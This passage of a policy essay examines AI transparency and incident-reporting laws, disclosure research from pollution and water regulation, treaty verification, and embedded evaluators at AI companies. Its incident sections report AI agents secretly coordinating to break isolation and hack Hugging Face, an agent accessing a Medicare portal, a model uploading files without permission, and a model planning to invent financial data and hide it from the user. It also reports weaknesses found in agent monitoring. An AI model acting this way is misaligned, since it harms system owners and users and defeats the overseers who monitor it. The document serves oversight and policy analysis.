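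SB 53 closes part of this gap. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, a company needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. Only officials with a need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, no state requires an outsider to check that the company sent what it should.

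The AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. Developers who signed the code must assess risks during development, but only for models they plan to release.

Government work is even more secret. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and it does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported on an August meeting at which the White House tried to clear up confusion among leading companies about the rules for frontier models. Smaller laboratories were unhappy that they couldn't see those rules.

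Congress could also override the states. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and two House members, one from each party, had a draft Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

### Employees who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update their directors on it every quarter.

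An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct. The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter criticized this weakness. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a partial remedy: making it illegal for a company to lie about following its own framework. An employee who exposed such a lie would then be reporting illegal conduct, so existing protections would apply. SB 53 includes this ban.

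The letter also called for protection for people who go public after other channels fail. None of the three state laws adds this protection. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects people who go public if authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and adds no regulation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses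 it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the results.

None of the four layers involves publishing anything, telling a government or a victim about an incident, or protecting employees who speak up. The Accord names no common auditor or test method and has no penalties. A redacted audit report eventually becomes public under the Illinois law, but the Accord does not require sharing it beyond the company's board.

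The wording is also weak. A former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Nobody could prove that a company had breached such a statement. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. One sentence in the Accord is firmer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. The Accord also says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

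A voluntary promise can still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues note that American judges decide negligence by what was reasonable, which may require more than custom does. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not having a working radio, although most tugs had none. A company that endorsed outside audits in September 2026 and then skipped them might find it harder to argue that audits were unreasonable.

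The administration has not permanently committed to self-policing. A new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### Do companies keep their published promises?

The record of earlier promises is mixed. In 2023, leading companies promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Transformer reported that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, and OpenAI published no system card (the usual safety report) for GPT-4.1. Google may not have technically broken its promise, which set no deadline. SB 53 now requires the summary to be published no later than the model.

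Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments from 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores rely on public evidence, a company that does the work privately gets the same score as one that does nothing, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can confirm than of how many promises companies broke.

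The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. Some companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the rest from public documents. The average score was about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release.

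The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so most of the gain disappeared within a year. The average fell partly because the researchers added harder questions and some secretive companies that earlier editions had left out. The index also counts many things that have little to do with catastrophic risk. But it shows that companies disclosed little before SB 53 took effect, so a later edition could help show whether the law made a difference.

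### Two incidents of 2026

Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents show what these laws would have told the public.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 11–13 July | June |
| Discovery | Hugging Face knew by 16 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI learned of it in August |
| Notice to those affected | Hugging Face announced the breach itself on 16 July | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
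| Publication | OpenAI's technical report appeared on 26 August | The Australian government later spoke about it |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim publicly disclosed the incident before OpenAI knew it was responsible. In the Australian case, OpenAI told the government at least ten weeks after the intrusion and at least ten days after it found out.

Whether SB 53 required a report depends on its definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require death, injury or a realised catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). Nobody has reported such harm from either break-in. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

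The Hugging Face attack might fit this fourth kind. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated it and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Secret coordination looks like a way to evade controls, but a lawyer could argue that the agents broke their isolation without deceiving anyone. The law exempts tests designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. If the attack counted, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report to California was due by 4 August. That report would be exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders have no right to learn whether OpenAI filed one.

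The argument that OpenAI had to report the Medicare access is weaker, unless the agent deceived OpenAI too. If the access was reportable, a report on 10 September would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, but they use the same definition of an incident, so their shorter deadlines would not have made either break-in reportable.

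The European code comes closer to requiring a report. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. For Hugging Face, that deadline would have been 25 July. The requirement applied only if the models were on the European market or on their way to it. The report would have gone to the AI Office, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone in July.

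Ordinary privacy law makes whoever holds the data responsible for notifying people of a breach. An Australian agency must tell people about a breach of their personal information if serious harm is likely, but it can't do so until it knows of the breach. For part of August and early September, OpenAI knew of the Medicare access but the government apparently did not. None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the victim when its agents break into a system, though it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

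The fines give companies little extra reason to report in doubtful cases. Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a company $100 million in lost business, and that if it hid the incident and was exposed, it would lose the same business and also pay California's maximum fine of $1 million. In the earlier deterrence formula, G is 100 and L is 1, so reporting is cheaper only if the chance of exposure exceeds 99%. For a company with revenue of $25 billion, the European maximum would be $750 million, which lowers the threshold to about 12%. Lawsuits and lost trust would lower both thresholds, but regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, which raises them.

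### What happened when factories and water companies had to disclose

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the best evidence comes from older right-to-know laws. Under a 1986 law passed after the Bhopal disaster, American factories report their toxic releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half in about a decade.

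Investors noticed the figures. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the government first published it in 1989. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the 40 companies with the largest unexpected falls in share price later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

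It is less clear how much pollution actually fell. The inventory began nationwide, so there was no similar group of factories without it to compare against, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could also have reduced pollution. Factories also estimate their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured air. They also checked the reports against a pattern found in many natural sets of numbers, in which about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1. The figures for lead and nitric acid departed from this pattern, which suggests that some were inaccurate.

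A factory may also drop out of the inventory when its use of a chemical falls slightly below the reporting threshold. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same share applied nationally, a reported fall of 45% would be a real fall of about 27%.

Drinking water offers a better test of whether disclosure changes conduct. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report contaminants and any violations of health standards each year. Suppliers with more than 10,000 customers had to mail them the report, while smaller ones could publicise it less directly. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to study 517 Massachusetts suppliers between 1990 and 2003. They compared the change in violations at suppliers that had to mail the reports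 with the change at the others. Mailing cut total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

This is much stronger evidence than the national fall in toxic releases because the smaller suppliers faced the same weather and regulators, though large and small suppliers differ in other ways. In a later paper, *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead found signs that some Massachusetts suppliers took extra water samples to avoid recording a violation.

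Later research undermined a famous example of disclosure working. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hygiene grades in restaurant windows had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that a major salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades appeared, and that admissions then fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

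### How much of this applies to AI?

The water study is encouraging in one respect, because the reports worked even though customers couldn't switch suppliers, much as most people can't opt out of the risks of AI. The reports must have worked some other way, perhaps through complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment.

But in Massachusetts the effect came from mailing the reports, and the AI laws only require companies to post documents on their websites. Water reports also compare a measured amount with a legal limit. AI companies choose their own tests and thresholds, so a reader can't easily tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. A company can also repeat a test or change its method until the result looks acceptable, much as a water utility can take extra samples.

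The toxic-release studies suggest that naming companies matters, since investors punished particular firms. The state laws remove this pressure for AI incidents. California's yearly incident reports, due from 1 January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated. Confidential reports may help officials respond to a danger, but they can't expose a company to public pressure. The published frameworks and risk summaries do name the company, so any effect of public pressure is more likely to show up there.

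Independent measurement would help as much with AI as it did with air pollution. The Illinois auditors, who start in 2028, are the closest equivalent to air monitors in the American laws. Even then, a study like the Massachusetts one will be hard to repeat, because there are only a few large frontier developers and nearly all face the same laws at the same time.

So far, the evidence on whether disclosure changes conduct consists only of individual cases. On 30 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Within about a month, Anthropic had published changes to its security practices and said it planned an independent review with METR. The timing suggests that publicity about OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records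 more closely, though Anthropic might have found and fixed the same problems without it.

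## How much of what inspectors see should the public see?

Inspectors under an AI treaty would learn far more than today's laws make public. Developers could also show some of this information to evaluators, vetted outside specialists who are allowed to examine a company's models and records. Inspectors would not always need the most access, because some would work for a rival government. For example, an American evaluator could safely read an American company's training code, while a Chinese inspector would need only proof that the training stayed within the agreed limit.

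### Sorting the information

The division below follows from the earlier arguments about what helps the public and what helps a rival or a criminal.

| Information | Public | Vetted evaluators | Treaty inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What happened and at which company, once the victim knows | Full logs and interviews with staff | Logs that help distinguish an accident from an attack |
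| Test results | Method, score and the testers' confidence | Full answers, including dangerous ones | Pass or fail for a particular model |
| Safety arguments | The argument, with redactions | The full argument and its evidence | Any parts that the treaty makes a condition of training or release |
| Scale of AI-run research | How much research a company leaves to AI | Records of what the AI systems did | How much compute each site spends on research |
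| Training methods | The goals and principles a model should follow | Details that bear on a risk, read on site | Proof that a run obeyed the rules, without the code |
| Model weights | Nothing, unless the developer releases them | Use of the model on the company's machines | A hash |

Incident reports are the easiest to publish, because describing what went wrong rarely reveals how to build a model. OpenAI published six in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one case, a model uploaded a file to the internet without permission so that it could cite it in its answer. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said it would disclose such incidents more systematically, including harmless ones.

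OpenAI acknowledged that six cases don't show how often its models misbehave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued the company in November, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That figure is an allegation, and he may be counting different things, but the public needs totals as well as examples.

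The scale of AI-run research matters because capabilities could jump suddenly if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. IFP wants frontier companies to publish information about this trend and Congress to require transparency about how those companies manage the risks. If a company published the percentage of its research done by AI, a rival couldn't learn from that figure how the company had automated the work, though it might learn that it was falling behind.

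### Four options for research at the frontier

The AI Futures Project would publish much more than this. In July 2026, it compared four ways of handling frontier research as part of Plan A, its proposal for a supervised US–China deal. It guessed what share of new algorithms would leak to secret projects under each approach.

| Option | What outsiders would get | Estimated leak | Could they judge safety arguments? |
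|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and documents, but no model weights | 67% | Yes, very well |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, perhaps with redactions | 47% | Depends on the redactions |
| Algorithmic security | Use of the finished models only | 14% | No |
| Halt to large-scale research | Nothing new to see | None | No new arguments needed |

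The project calls these percentages very rough best guesses. Its members say they are not security experts and would welcome forecasts from people who are. Some progress would not spread even under total transparency, because it consists of large training datasets, which are harder to copy than ideas. Under filtered transparency, researchers could leak many algorithms, because they could go home at night and many algorithms are simple enough to memorise. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would have to live on site with no outside contact.

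The project prefers total research transparency. Model weights and some other sensitive data would go into a store that no human could open. Anyone could request the rest, including code and the AI systems' written reasoning, and a public database would keep a copy of everything released. Releases would be limited to one megabyte a second, which is about 86 gigabytes a day or roughly 40 million pages of plain text, and an auction would set the order of requests. Members of the public could also rent chips on the research campus and run experiments on partly trained models.

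The project prefers this mainly because it fears bad regulation more than it fears secret projects. Without public evidence, officials judging a new training method would depend on experts employed by the company that wanted to use it. Rival companies could review the method, but they might all oppose rules for their industry. If the evidence were public, any competent researcher could point out a mistake, and many more people could use the latest models for alignment research.

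The project also favours openness because it makes power harder to abuse. A company that secretly trained its model to favour the company's owners would leave public evidence of it. If a regulator punished a company, courts and voters could see whether the company had done something dangerous or had only displeased the government.

The project concedes that its preferred option would help secret projects the most, and it expects companies to avoid safety tests that might embarrass them. Leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan because it would help their competitors catch up.

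How much would a secret project gain? Suppose that legal research makes training ten times as efficient, and that a project which learns a fraction f of the advances becomes 10^f times as efficient. Under total transparency, filtered transparency and algorithmic security, the gains are then

10^0.67 ≈ 4.7, 10^0.47 ≈ 3.0 and 10^0.14 ≈ 1.4.

Publishing everything would make hidden chips about 1.6 times as useful as under filtered transparency, and 3.4 times as useful as under a sealed site. If filtered reports leak nearly half of all advances, full publication does fairly little extra harm. If a well-run filter could hold the leak to 20%, full publication would make hidden chips about three times as useful as under that filter, and the choice would be much harder. *Additional research for plan a* reports substantial uncertainty about secret projects and says its writers had different intuitions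 about them.

Outsiders have criticised the plan on several grounds. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee supports the idea but says it would be very hard to achieve, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The employee expects that a more limited system of outside audits will have to suffice.

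The project also argues that companies would have less reason to look for new algorithms if they had to share them. A commenter in an online discussion of Plan A objected that most progress in AI has come from researchers who gave their discoveries away. Google published the transformer design, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. Compulsory sharing may weaken a company's motive to look for new algorithms, but not that of an academic who would have published anyway.

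*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports public knowledge of how developers train AI, though it objects to much else in the plan. But a commenter there argued that governments able to carry out such a plan would benefit more from a version that keeps power in their own hands. This is a serious problem for public access to the information, because Washington and Beijing must see each other's research for the deal to work, but they don't have to show their citizens anything.

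### Citizens as inspectors

Governments might have a reason to inform citizens if citizens helped catch treaty violations. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the wartime atomic bomb project and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, proposed such a role for citizens in a world without nuclear weapons and called it societal verification. People would report violations by their own government to an international authority, and each member country would pass a law making such reports a right and a civic duty.

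Rotblat's idea covers more people than a whistleblower programme for AI staff. An electrician who wires a secret data centre, or a neighbour who hears its cooling fans, could also report it. But they would need to see that the building was missing from the register of data centres their government had declared. If only inspectors could read the register, the electrician and the neighbour would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

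People who report violations are hard to protect. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had broken no treaty, since it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also had no law like the one Rotblat wanted, though a government that was cheating could ignore such a law.

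Open-source investigators run less risk because they can study public records and commercial satellite images from another country. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, which may have had help from an intelligence service, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. A research institute in Washington published satellite pictures of the site that December, and international inspectors visited in February 2003. In 2021 the American researchers Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Epoch AI's map of data centres relies on similar methods.

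These methods can find large construction projects but not training runs. They also reveal more about open countries than closed ones. An investigator in Beijing can read American building permits, court filings and newspapers, while an investigator in Washington can find much less of this material about China. Satellites partly make up for the difference. A treaty could reduce it further by requiring both countries to publish the same basic facts about each large data centre.

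Total research transparency would extend this kind of scrutiny to what happens inside the buildings. The AI Futures Project argues that a company planning a forbidden training run could prepare for a few overworked auditors but couldn't predict what thousands of strangers would look for in its records. The argument is plausible for rule-breaking at known sites, but it doesn't apply to a hidden site, which publishes nothing.

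### When publicity makes a deal harder

States that already fear what inspectors might learn will be more reluctant to accept inspections if the findings will be made public. Publication also makes it harder for a government to back down. If a finding stays private, the government can correct an honest mistake without looking guilty or weak.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their missile agreements, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. The Soviet Union complained there that shelters over American missile silos hid the work underneath from its satellites. The United States said the shelters protected the work from the weather, but eventually made them smaller. If the complaint had been public, American politicians might have found it hard to defend any change.

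AI companies would also press their governments to keep doubtful findings private, because a false public accusation could wipe billions off a company's value within hours. But keeping findings private lets governments ignore a violation for years. A treaty could give the two sides a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to settle a doubt in private before the verifier had to publish a statement. The accused site would have to stop its large training runs during that period, for the reasons given earlier about speed.

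### What nuclear and chemical inspectors publish

The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement forbids the agency to publish what it learns from inspections or share it with other states. The agency can give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it, but the board needs a country's consent to publish even a summary of that country's nuclear material. Each year the agency publishes its conclusions, naming the countries where it believes all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but not the stock lists, measurements or camera images behind those conclusions. Its regular reports on Iran go to member governments as restricted documents, but journalists usually quote them the same day.

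Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can read each other's declarations, subject to secrecy rules, while the public gets mostly totals and general results from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW staff must keep confidential information secret for five years after they leave. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in England, the OPCW published a summary confirming Britain's findings about the identity of the poison, but put the chemical's name and structure in a classified report for member states.

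An AI verifier could similarly announce that a model had failed a biological-weapons test and keep the model's answers confidential. But secrecy can damage the public trust that a verifier needs. In 2019 someone leaked an internal OPCW assessment that conflicted with the organization's published report on a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Russia and Syria used the leak to attack the whole investigation. The OPCW defended its conclusions, and in 2023 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force. The leak might have done less harm if the OPCW had published the disagreement itself and explained why it rejected the dissenting view.

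Neither agency is a good model for informing the public about risk, because both were set up to reassure governments that other governments were following a rule. Someone who wants to know whether a permitted AI model is dangerous would learn very little from a yearly statement that every country had stayed under its compute cap.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are a compromise between publishing everything and trusting the company. They work inside an AI company, see confidential material and tell the public their conclusions. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access".

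Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

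On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had admitted six people from METR, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The most detailed public terms are for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

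| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for agreed questions |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; limited contact with staff |
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, within those limits | Approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
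| Who decides what to publish | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, agreed categories | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though Anthropic says it tries to share such details when a risk justifies it. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners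 answer to a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't make them leave.

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Such conversations help evaluators discover what they have missed. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

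The other three assignments are also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that Transluce can't publish its results for models used only inside OpenAI. He still thinks the projects are worthwhile and the evaluators well chosen.

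Zvi also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, apparently over information shared in an outside safety collaboration. Balesni had watched evaluators bargain for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary, given what Altman had promised. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, current employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

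Outside evaluators have already produced findings that the public would not otherwise have. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from its public risk report. Readers can still learn from the review whether someone who saw those passages accepts the company's argument.

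A company that sets the terms of access still affects what evaluators find and publish. The METR employee quoted in Planned Obsolescence describes an earlier review of several companies in which METR had to justify each question in advance. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of finding a problem it hadn't already thought of. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

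Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Much of this conflict would disappear if a public body chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all frontier developers. The scientific limits would remain, though. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

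China has little reason to rely on evaluators whom American companies invite and can exclude, so these arrangements can't replace treaty inspections. But a treaty could adopt the publication terms METR has at Anthropic. Governments would agree in advance on narrow categories of information to keep secret, and inspectors would publish their conclusions without needing permission. If a redaction left them unable to say whether a state had complied, they could say so publicly.
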